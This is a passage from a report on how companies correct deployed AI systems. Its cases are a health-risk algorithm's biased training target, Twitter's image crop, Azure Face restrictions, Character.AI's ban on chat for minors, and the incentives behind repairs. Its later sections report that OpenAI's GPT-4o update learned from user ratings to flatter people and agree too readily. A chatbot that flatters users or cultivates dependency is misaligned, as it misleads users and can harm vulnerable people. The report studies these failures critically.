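Retraining the model is the deepest change. The provider can change the training target, the outcome the model learns to predict. If the hiring tool learned to predict which applicants recruiters would like, it probably copied their dislike of career breaks, and the provider could have it predict later job performance instead. The provider can also add data, which helps when the target is sound but the training data has too few examples of some people. In March 2020 an academic study found that speech-to-text products across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white speakers. Microsoft (2022) admitted that its tests before release had not covered enough of the variety in people's speech. It brought in a sociolinguist and set out to collect more varied recordings, but gave no figure for how much the gap narrowed.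 Retraining may also change the model's behavior in ways that customers did not ask for.

Moving a cut-off is much cheaper, and a deployer can often do it without the provider's help. It changes how many people the system selects but not their ranking. If the hiring tool gives low scores to people with career breaks, the employer could reach them by lowering the cut-off, but would also have to interview everyone ranked above them.

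Output filters block or rewrite particular results. A provider could use one to stop a tool that summarises applications from mentioning age or pregnancy. The model itself stays the same, so it may still write colder summaries for older or pregnant applicants. A filter also catches only what its makers thought to look for.

Human review lets a person overrule the system in individual cases. It works best when the reviewer has information the system lacks and enough time to use it. For example, if a hiring tool ranks 1,000 applicants and the recruiter sees only the top 300, the recruiter can't reconsider any of the other 700.

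A company can disclose a system's limits to its customers or to the people the system affects. Microsoft warns in its Azure Face documentation that it has not tested the service heavily on people under 18 or over 65. A care home could read this warning and choose another way of identifying residents. If the home buys the service anyway, the warning does not help a resident whom the system fails to recognise.

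Restricting access changes who can use a system and for what. Microsoft restricted Custom Neural Voice, which makes a synthetic voice that sounds nearly identical to a real person's. It limited which customers could use the service, defined acceptable uses and added technical checks to confirm that the speaker was taking part. The voices are just as convincing as before, so the protection depends on how well Microsoft chooses its customers and whether they follow the terms.

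A provider can also remove one function and keep the rest, as Google did with its gender labels, or withdraw the whole product. Removal prevents new harm from that function or product, but it does not reverse past decisions, delete data already collected or stop customers from buying the same thing elsewhere. A provider may instead go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did in 2025 after an update made GPT-4o too flattering, but that helps only if the earlier version was acceptable.

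### A new training target for a health-risk algorithm

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. These programmes are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to choose whom to consider. By industry estimates, tools of this type assess about 200 million people a year.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used tools for scoring patients' risk. Their records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, and included each patient's risk score and later health. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

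At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the cutoff were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. A repaired tool would probably not reach that figure, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which is not available when a model makes its predictions.

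The tool's fault was in its training target. The manufacturer had trained it to predict how much a patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. It did not use race as an input, and it predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But care for Black patients with a given number of chronic conditions cost $1,801 a year less than for white patients with the same number, so the tool underestimated how ill Black patients were even though it predicted their spending accurately. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including poverty, difficulty in getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' own biases.

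*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) points out that conventional validity tests would have cleared the model, because cost is a reliable and well-measured quantity. A lower cut-off for Black patients would have brought more of them into the programme, but the tool would still have ranked them by expected spending, so those who had the most trouble getting care would have remained near the bottom.

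The researchers trained three models of their own on the hospital's data, changing only the target.

| Training target | Black share of the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

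There are reasonable arguments for each of these targets, but the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group nearly doubles from the first row to the last. The model trained on illness is worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a buyer that wants the programme to save money.

Human review corrected very little. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions, regardless of the original score, would have raised the figure to 29.2%. The result closely followed the tool's scores even though the doctors had each patient's records. However, administrative rules on who could enrol may explain some of the shortfall from 29.2%.

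After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on its own national data for 3,695,943 patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same data, inputs and training method but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

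This is strong evidence that the repair worked on past records, but not that it improved patients' care, because the manufacturer was still planning to put the improvements into a future version when the paper came out in October 2019. A better score helps a patient only if the hospital installs the new version, a doctor acts on the score and the programme has a place. Because places are limited, some people who would have had one before will not get one under a fairer tool.

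Later research has made this type of fault easier to check for. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method of comparing possible targets before building a full model. The method identified cost as the biased choice using a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. For the same health-risk problem, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examined the choice of inputs, which a provider can also change.

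### The end of Twitter's automatic image crop

In 2018 Twitter (now X) began using a model to crop photos for timeline previews. The model had learned from eye-tracking data to predict where people would look first, and it centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. In September 2020 users noticed that the crops seemed to favour white faces. WHYY's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* describes two of their examples. In one, the preview of a video call showed a white user and cut out his Black colleague. In the other, the preview of a picture of Barack Obama and Senator Mitch McConnell showed only McConnell.

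Twitter had tested its image-cropping model for racial and gender bias before release. According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), staff put two faces from different groups in one image, recorded which face the model chose, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups. They found no bias, but the test was so small that it would usually have missed a real preference of a few percentage points. In 200 trials, a model with no preference could easily choose one group anywhere from 43% to 57% of the time.

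Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, ran a similar test for the company with 10,000 trials per pair, using photos of celebrities. A model with no preference would choose each group half the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives the differences from 50%, in percentage points:

| Comparison | Group chosen more often | Difference from 50% | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
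|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 8 | 0.72 |
| White and Black people | White people | 4 | 0.85 |
| White and Black women | White women | 7 | 0.75 |
| White and Black men | White men | 2 | 0.92 |

The last column applies the impact ratio to these results. If Twitter had used the 0.80 pass mark from hiring, the overall racial difference that users had complained about would have passed, but the preferences for women over men and for white women over Black women would have failed.

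Users had also complained that the crop sometimes showed a woman's body instead of her face. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photos of each sex and found that no more than three in 100 crops missed the head, usually because the model had picked out something like the number on a sports shirt. They pointed out that a viewer who sees only a woman's torso doesn't know why the photo was cropped that way, so the picture may still demean her.

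The researchers suspected that the model responded to contrast, such as light skin against a dark background, but could not confirm it. They could better explain why small differences in score mattered so much. The system always cropped around the single highest-scoring point, so it never chose a person whose score was even slightly lower. If thousands of people posted the same group photo, they all got the same crop.

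Twitter could have fixed its photo-cropping tool in several ways. It could have picked the centre of the crop at random, favouring higher-scoring points, though the same photo might then look different each time. It could have averaged the positions of the highest-scoring points, but in a photo with one person on each side, this might have centred the crop on the empty space between them. It could also have let users choose from a few crops or mark the centre themselves, which would have meant extra work with every photo.

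Yee and colleagues recommended removing Twitter's automatic crop. Their main concern was that it took the choice of what to show away from the person posting the picture, and it would still have done so if it had chosen Black and white people equally often. The model could not determine whether a photo showed two engineers or two suspects, or what its owner meant by it. Twitter agreed, concluding that how to crop an image is "a decision best made by people".

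In March 2021 Twitter began showing photos of standard proportions in full to a small group of users instead of cropping them, and in May it extended this to everyone. This removed the racial difference for those photos because Twitter no longer chose which face to show. Twitter reported positive feedback from the trial but no figures. Users had to scroll further because cropped photos had let them see more posts at once.

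### New limits on Azure Face

On 21 June 2022 Microsoft announced that Azure Face would stop inferring emotion, gender, age, smiles, facial hair, hair and makeup. New customers could not use these functions from that day, but existing customers could use them until 30 June 2023. Microsoft explained that experts did not agree on what an emotion is, and that the link between expressions and feelings varied across regions, groups and situations. It also said that customers could misuse any of these inferences to stereotype people or deny them services.

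Hill (2022) reported in *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for 'Responsible A.I.'* that activists and academics had been objecting to face analysis software for years. Outside audits, including Gender Shades, had also shown that commercial services misclassified the gender of some groups far more often than others. Microsoft acted when it released a new version of its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules that turn its principles into requirements for product teams. The standard required systems to be fit for their purpose, and the company decided that general-purpose emotion inference was not.

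Microsoft kept selling facial recognition, which matches a face to a known person, but made customers apply for it and state what they wanted it for. Existing customers had a year to get approval. They included Uber, which used the technology to check that the person driving was the registered driver, as Fortune (2022) reported. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* (2022) confirms that the new rule covered identifying and verifying people. Customers could still detect faces in images, for instance to blur them, without applying.

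Microsoft also said it would continue to build the retired functions into some accessibility applications, such as Seeing AI, its app that describes their surroundings to blind people.

The restrictions were still in force in 2026, though Microsoft's account of them had become inconsistent. The May 2026 version of Microsoft's *What is the Azure Face service?* describes only emotion and gender as retired. It lists age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup as "limited", and a customer with a responsible use for them can email the Azure Face team. The service's transparency note, as it stood in June 2026, describes all seven attributes as retired for general use and reserved for selected accessibility purposes.

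Microsoft has also restricted facial recognition to "managed" customers, meaning those who work directly with a Microsoft account team, and approves them at its sole discretion. This condition has little to do with how a customer plans to use the technology. It probably makes customers easier to supervise, but it excludes small firms with harmless purposes and no account team. Microsoft loosened the rule in April 2023 by letting approved software companies pass access on to their own clients, who don't need Microsoft's formal approval. The company has banned use by or for US police departments since June 2020.

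Microsoft has explained its reasons in detail but has said very little about the results. Its announcements do not include the number of customers who used emotion inference, the number of applications it has refused, or any estimate of the misuse it has prevented. Outsiders can confirm that the rules exist, but not how strictly Microsoft applies them.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

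Character.AI let people create chatbot characters and talk with them for as long as they liked. Many of its users were teenagers, and some came to treat the chatbots as friends, therapists or romantic partners. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in 2024. His mother sued the company that October, alleging that its chatbot had abused him sexually and emotionally and that this led to his death. Several other families also sued.

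Character.AI tried narrower changes first. On the day of the Setzer lawsuit, it introduced measures to block sexual dialogue with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. In 2024 it also released a separate version of its chat for teenagers. These changes may have reduced explicit content, but a teenager can also become dependent on a chatbot through innocent conversation, which a filter on sexual content would not block.

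On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November (Nolan, 2025). Until then, it limited minors to two hours a day and planned to reduce the limit over the following weeks. Newser's *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025) reports that the company would also remove its special version for teenagers. Minors could still use other parts of the product, and Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* mentions new tools for making videos and stories with the characters. The company said it was responding to regulators, safety experts and parents. The earlier lawsuits may well have influenced the decision too, but their timing doesn't show how much.

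The ban works only if the company knows who is under 18. It planned to estimate users' ages with its own model, which used their conversations and other data, and with outside services such as Persona. If the model misclassifies a 15-year-old as an adult, they can carry on as before, while an adult misclassified as a minor loses the service or has to prove their age. There seems to be no public figure for how often either error happens.

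Early in 2026 Character.AI settled the families' cases for undisclosed amounts, and in October it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure in which a company can keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, describes the lawsuits and the filing without treating one as the cause of the other. In an article of 2 December, Dupré reported that the company had always struggled to make a profit, and that its bankruptcy papers showed large legal fees and running costs that exceeded its income. The lawsuits, the loss of teenage users and computing costs may all have contributed, but nobody has published an estimate of each one's share, so this sequence of events does not establish that the ban on minors ruined the business.

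The bankruptcy also exposed the record of past conversations, which the ban had not affected. The company put its app and user data up for auction, with an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm registered the day before Character.AI selected its bid. The data covered about 21 million accounts, including at least 2.1 million that belonged to minors. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that the deal placed no privacy limits on the buyer. Forty-two attorneys general opposed the sale, and *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) covered their complaint that the company had broken its promise never to sell user data.

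The terms had changed by the end of the auction. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs as the winner, with a bid of over $32 million. Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The chat service will continue, and the new owner will receive adult users' data but not the accounts or data of users under 18. The sale still needs court approval, and the court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026.

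Here too, excluding minors' accounts depends on identifying them correctly. The sale also includes the AI models, and deleting a conversation does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models and whether the company had a right to the data. A provider that removes a function on principle may have to deal separately with the data the function collected and the models trained on that data.

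### How the corrections compare

| | Who found the fault | How long correction took | Who bore the cost | What anyone measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-risk algorithm | Outside researchers with a hospital's records | Patients studied from 2013; new version still planned in October 2019 | Patients who missed out on care; researchers, who worked on the repair unpaid; the manufacturer | 84% less bias on past data; no published result from live use |
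| Twitter's crop | Users, then the company's researchers | About eight months from the complaints; about three years from launch | Twitter; users who preferred compact previews | The bias before removal; user feedback afterwards |
| Azure Face | Academics and activists, then an internal review | More than six years from the launch of emotion inference to its end for existing customers | Customers who had to apply or rebuild their software | No published result |
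| Character.AI | Families, regulators and safety experts | 13 months from the Setzer lawsuit to the ban | Families; teenagers who lost the service; the company | No published result that is easy to find |

In all of these cases, people outside the company raised the problem before the company made the main correction. Twitter came closest to finding its own fault, and a larger version of the test it had already designed would probably have revealed it. The manufacturer of the health-risk tool had the data to repeat the researchers' analysis, but it seems not to have compared patients' scores with their health until the researchers did. However, these cases are well known, and a company that finds and corrects a fault quietly would not appear in a list like this.

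Twitter was fastest partly because its users had no contracts and no software that relied on the image crop. Microsoft gave paying customers a year to adapt. Speed also depended on when the company accepted there was a problem, since Microsoft could have closed emotion inference to new customers at any time in the preceding five years.

The retrained health-risk tool has the best evidence because anyone who repairs a model has to compare the old version with the new one to know whether the repair worked. A company that removes a function can show that it is gone, but still doesn't know whether the removal achieved its aim, such as protecting teenagers or preventing discrimination, because people may have got round the restriction or moved to another product.

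The corrections helped hardly any of the people already harmed. The Character.AI families received settlements because they sued. The new training target did nothing for the patients the hospital had passed over in 2013, and most of them could not have known that a score had counted against them.

### When withdrawal is better than repair

Withdrawal makes most sense when a repair has no correct result to aim for. Patients assessed by the health-risk tool did differ in how ill they were, and the manufacturer could have it predict something closer to illness. No comparable fact determines which of two people a photo preview should show. More varied training data might have made Azure Face agree with human judges more consistently across groups, but it would not have settled whether a face reveals what someone feels.

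The decision to remove a function should also depend on how people will manage without it. Twitter could show the whole photo, and an app that wants to know a customer's age can ask, although the customer may lie. A hospital that scrapped its risk tool would still have more patients than places and would need another way to choose. Obermeyer made a similar argument in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, saying that people cannot manage millions of health variables on their own. The doctors in the study did little to offset the tool's bias, but they were working from a list the tool had produced, so their choices don't show how they would have done without it.

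The more serious the harm, the better a repair has to be. Removing 84% of the bias from a health programme is a large improvement and a good reason to install the new version at once. A filter that stopped 84% of dangerous conversations with children would still let many through. In that situation, a company can suspend the function and restore it only if tests show that the repair works. Character.AI instead introduced its first filter and kept open-ended chat available to minors for another 13 months.

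A company may also withdraw a function too readily, because finding the fault would be expensive or embarrassing, and then describe the decision as a matter of principle. Customers who still want the function may go to a less careful supplier. After Microsoft's decision on emotion inference, for example, employers could still buy similar software elsewhere.

Some people relied on the function for good reasons. A blind person, for example, may want to know whether the person opposite is smiling, and Microsoft's concern about discrimination was not about such users. The accessibility exception keeps that benefit, but apparently gives Microsoft's own app better terms than other apps. According to the overview of Azure Face, an outside developer can request the smile function but not emotion or gender.

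Character.AI's teenage users are a harder case because their attachment to the chatbots made the chats both risky and painful to lose. A lonely 16-year-old who confided mainly in a chatbot had less than four weeks between the announcement and the end of open-ended chat. The falling daily limits may have eased the loss. A longer transition might have eased it further, but it would also have prolonged conversations that the company had decided minors should not have.

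## How commercial incentives affect the work

Correcting a deployed system costs its provider money, but much of the benefit may go to people who don't pay the provider. For example, the manufacturer of the health-risk algorithm sold it to health systems, not to the Black patients whose needs it underestimated. Whether a company corrects a system depends partly on how much the company benefits and partly on who inside the company has to pay.

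### A simple model of the decision

If a company considers only its own finances, a repair pays when:

C < (p − q) × L + K

C is the full cost of the repair, including engineers' time, delays to other work and any revenue the company gives up. L is the size of a possible penalty, such as a fine or a legal settlement. The chance of that penalty is p without the repair and q with it. K is the profit from customers who would leave if the company did nothing.

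Suppose, to use invented figures, that repairing a hiring tool costs $1.5m and eliminates the risk of a $20m penalty. If the chance of the penalty is 2%, the repair saves the company an expected $0.4m, which is less than it costs, but if the chance is 10%, the expected saving is $2m and the repair is worth the money. Small changes to the example can reverse either answer.

| Situation | Cost of the repair | Expected benefit to the company | Does it pay? |
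|---|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of a penalty | $1.5m | $0.4m | No |
| 10% chance of a penalty | $1.5m | $2.0m | Yes |
| 10% chance, which the repair only halves | $1.5m | $1.0m | No |
| 2% chance, but the repair keeps customers worth $1.2m | $1.5m | $1.6m | Yes |
| 10% chance, but the repaired tool brings in $1m less | $2.5m | $2.0m | No |

In the basic version, the repair breaks even at a 7.5% chance of a penalty. Nobody can estimate this chance very precisely, especially for a new type of product under a new law, so a manager who wants to avoid the repair can easily settle on an estimate of 2%.

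A regulator can make the repair worth its cost by raising either the penalty or the chance of it. If the chance is 2%, the penalty would have to exceed $75m. Raising the chance may be more practical, and government examiners do something similar when they inspect US lenders.

The model also helps explain why companies wait. Managers may expect a critical news story or a warning letter to come before any penalty, and think they could still repair the tool in time. If so, waiting saves them $1.5m whenever no warning comes, but the tool keeps rejecting people in the meantime.

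### What the model leaves out

The biggest omission is harm that the company never pays for, which economists call an externality. Suppose the faulty tool does $6m of harm to the applicants it wrongly rejects. Repairing it would be worth four times what it costs, but at a 2% chance of a penalty the company would still lose $1.1m by doing so. Rejected applicants rarely know enough to complain, so most of the harm from a hiring tool could be an externality.

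The inequality also assumes that a company has one decision-maker and one budget. A repair may come out of a product team's budget this quarter, while a penalty falls on the whole company years later, perhaps after the product manager has moved on. Viganò, Hauser and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, interviewed nine people in responsible-AI jobs at Swiss organisations and two academics who advise such organisations. The interviewees mentioned money more often than any other obstacle. Companies often had no dedicated budget for the work, or underestimated how much it would cost and how long it would take. One interviewee said that ethical checks could make a project unviable, and that a business manager who badly wanted the project might look for ways around them.

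The formula also leaves out conviction. Some people want to repair a product because they think it is wrong to leave it as it is, whatever the chance of a fine. Counting their possible resignation as another cost would misdescribe why they act. They can also influence the company's decision, as Google employees did when they objected to Project Maven. But people with strong convictions often don't control the budget, and much of the research on responsible AI in companies is about what happens to people in that position.

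### What 161 studies found

The broadest evidence comes from the August 2026 review by Deng and colleagues, which covers 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in industry. The researchers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in several disciplines, and then followed citations until they found nothing new. The earliest study dates from 2019, and the search ended in August 2025. Two of the researchers recorded each study's methods and findings, and the whole team grouped the findings into themes.

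The review reports progress since about 2023. Companies test for fairness more routinely and have created jobs such as responsible-AI engineer and AI policy analyst, and some have set up committees to oversee the work. Teams increasingly record failures that users report. At some companies, good documentation of how a model performs now counts towards employees' performance targets, whereas earlier it depended on volunteers. Practitioners also use fairness toolkits on real products, while many participants in the early studies had never heard of them. In one of the few studies that followed the same people over time, Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they felt that their field had come to take ethics more seriously.

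More than 120 of the 161 papers say companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development, and the complaint is as common in recent papers as in early ones. Product teams set the timetable and the budget, so the people checking for bias may have time only for a superficial test. Senior managers, including some who are responsible for ethics, tend to spend their hiring budgets on product development. Staff meet the most resistance when their advice would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups find the work harder still because they are trying to survive and usually have no specialist team.

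These findings are compatible, because a company can hire its first five responsible-AI specialists and still assign 500 engineers to new features. Someone may now measure a deployed system's faults but still have to ask the product team for time to correct them.

The evidence has clear limits. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 of the studies, while only three observed people at work in detail and only two ran controlled experiments. Most participants were Western, and just nine studies included anyone from Asia. The figure of more than 120 counts papers that mention the problem, so it does not show what share of companies have it. People who work on responsible AI may also be inclined to think it deserves more money, as most specialists do about their own field. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft's own practices fall within the subject.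 That might have made them generous about the industry's progress, though their main finding about priorities is critical of the industry.

### The standing of ethics staff before 2023

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) is based on what 26 practitioners at 19 organisations said about their work, mostly in late 2019. Eleven did responsible-AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone instead of in a team. Some volunteers had trouble explaining this work in their performance reviews because their companies judged them on measures such as revenue, clicks and new users.

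Most of the organisations acted only under outside pressure, usually from the press. Practitioners could get a manager's attention by asking what would happen if ProPublica, the news organisation that had investigated COMPAS, found out about a problem. They also argued that a fault is much cheaper to correct before launch than afterwards. That is a good argument for testing a new product, but it does not help with one that customers already use, and it may even count against a repair because the repair now costs more.

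Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Few of their colleagues were openly hostile to the work. Product teams tended to agree that ethics was important but say they had a launch date to meet. Senior managers had little reason to delay someone else's product over an ethical problem. One director, who did not work on ethics, said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team because problems rarely surfaced, although academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

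One interviewee, called James in the study, had interned at a company that made money by keeping users engaged. His team was supposed to find evidence that the company would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. This is almost exactly the inequality above, with the burden of proof on the people who wanted the repair. He never saw evidence strong enough. The company's data systems were not set up to provide it, and proving the claim would have required predicting the future.

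James also had three bosses in three months. Frequent reorganisations were hard on ethics staff, who usually had no power to order a change and relied on knowing the right people. Some avoided the subject's vocabulary, including an interviewee, Kate, who rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. Another interviewee, Dave, left his company because he expected to be the one who would have to report a serious fault and saw nothing in place to protect him if he did. Ali and colleagues found that such risks fell particularly on people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work.

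Both studies relied on people who were willing to talk. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to recruit 25, partly because many had signed confidentiality agreements. Since then, more people have gained official roles and fewer have to improvise. But the newer studies in the 161-paper review still describe some of those roles as insecure, and staff as burnt out from doing the work of people the company never hired.

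### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

The same review found little research on companies that develop the most advanced AI models. OpenAI's accounts of a failed update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, partly fill that gap. OpenAI wrote that it overrode its own testers because users seemed to like the product.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since releasing it in May 2024. In one stage of training, the model writes responses to prompts and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. The scores combine several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings can favor flattery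 because people sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery under control.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests before release and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with other users'. But some of the expert testers who chatted with the model thought it felt "slightly off". OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. It had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it released the update.

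OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, tells them not to be sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had released a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted. The principle was loosely defined but had no measure or pass mark, so it could not outweigh data showing that people liked the product.

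*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. By April 2025, the share of people who came back to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure of success. Four employees said that the version OpenAI chose had stood out in the A/B test partly because users were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone warned that this version was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. OpenAI's own posts mention "usage patterns" among the things it examines in such tests, but do not discuss return rates. A spokesperson said the company looks at whether people return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful.

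When people keep returning to a product, it is usually fair to infer that it helps them. This inference is weaker for a chatbot that some people confide in, because they may return because they have become dependent on it. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or unhappy people might simply use a chatbot more. Either way, heavy use is poor evidence that a chatbot is helping someone.

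### The rollback and the new release checks

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users complained at once, and by Sunday the company had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Twitter had taken about eight months to remove its automatic crop. It helped that OpenAI had an old version ready and that its own users noticed the fault and complained loudly in public.

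The correction was less complete than it looked. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also too flattering, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said as much about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. In the model above, going back further had a higher C and a smaller benefit, since the vocal complaints that made up much of the benefit had already died down.

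Some of the most serious harm was harder for OpenAI to see than the flattery users were mocking, because the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The two reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. The cases show why the number of complaints was a poor guide to the amount of harm, though they do not show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis or which version was responsible.

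OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and would give more to users' long-term satisfaction. In its fuller account, it said problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, would now block a launch, even if the evidence was only testers' impressions and the A/B results were good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try updates early, and announce even small changes along with their known limitations.

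These are sensible changes, and the first addresses the decision that went wrong. The tests were overdue, since OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one for sycophancy in 2022. But OpenAI's post does not specify how much flattery is too much, or who may stop a launch when the product team disagrees. Testers had already expressed doubts in April, so whether the new rule helps depends on whether OpenAI would act on similar doubts about a product that people like using.

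### The protests over GPT-4o's removal

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. It presented the change mainly as a technical improvement, although GPT-5 was also less inclined to flatter people and better at resisting delusional ideas. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) noted that accounts lost the older models as soon as they received the new one. Google had often given business customers of its Vision API 90 days to test a much smaller change.

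Many users were furious. Some said they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post, with 10,000 upvotes, from someone who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within about a day, Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan. On 12 August it returned as a standard option for all paying users, and VentureBeat reported that Altman had pledged to give "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

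In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the protest's first nine days. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13% described relying on it for work or complained that GPT-5 did the work less well. One person who used it as a creative partner called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". Others objected mainly that nobody had asked them. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, so we can learn from them why some people were angry but not how many ChatGPT users agreed.

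The protest suggests that customer pressure won't always make a company behave responsibly. In April, user complaints pushed OpenAI away from a flattering model. In August, user complaints pushed it to bring back GPT-4o, which was more flattering than GPT-5. Both sets of users had reasonable grounds, and people who had built their work around GPT-4o deserved some warning. But a company that followed the loudest complaints would have adopted a principle against flattery in the spring and made an exception to it by the end of the summer.

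In September, OpenAI tried a compromise and began moving some sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. This let people keep GPT-4o while reducing its role in the conversations most likely to go wrong. But users who had fought to keep it might not be talking to it, and the switching became another subject of the dispute, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026).

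Researchers at Stanford University and MIT found that GPT-5 handled conversations about mental health better than GPT-4o had, but some users found it cold. In October OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, according to four people with access to its internal messages. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI also let users choose a friendlier personality for the chatbot. A chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic, but the staff responsible for maintaining that distinction were now working towards a target that measured only use. This does not prove that OpenAI gave up any safety for growth.

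OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models had the warmth and creativity people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The company did not say whether that figure included people with free accounts, who had been unable to choose GPT-4o since August. The share may have been much higher among users who could choose it. Fifteen days is also not obviously "plenty of notice" for anyone who depended on the model.

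Software developers fared better. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that they could still use GPT-4o through the company's programming interface. But Wu points out that four days later OpenAI removed the version closest to ChatGPT's, leaving only older ones. Wu collected 61,846 public posts from the campaign up to the end of March 2026 and argues that a technically better model may not replace what people valued in the old one. The sample has the same bias towards protesters as Lai's, but the campaign was evidently more than a brief outburst of anger.

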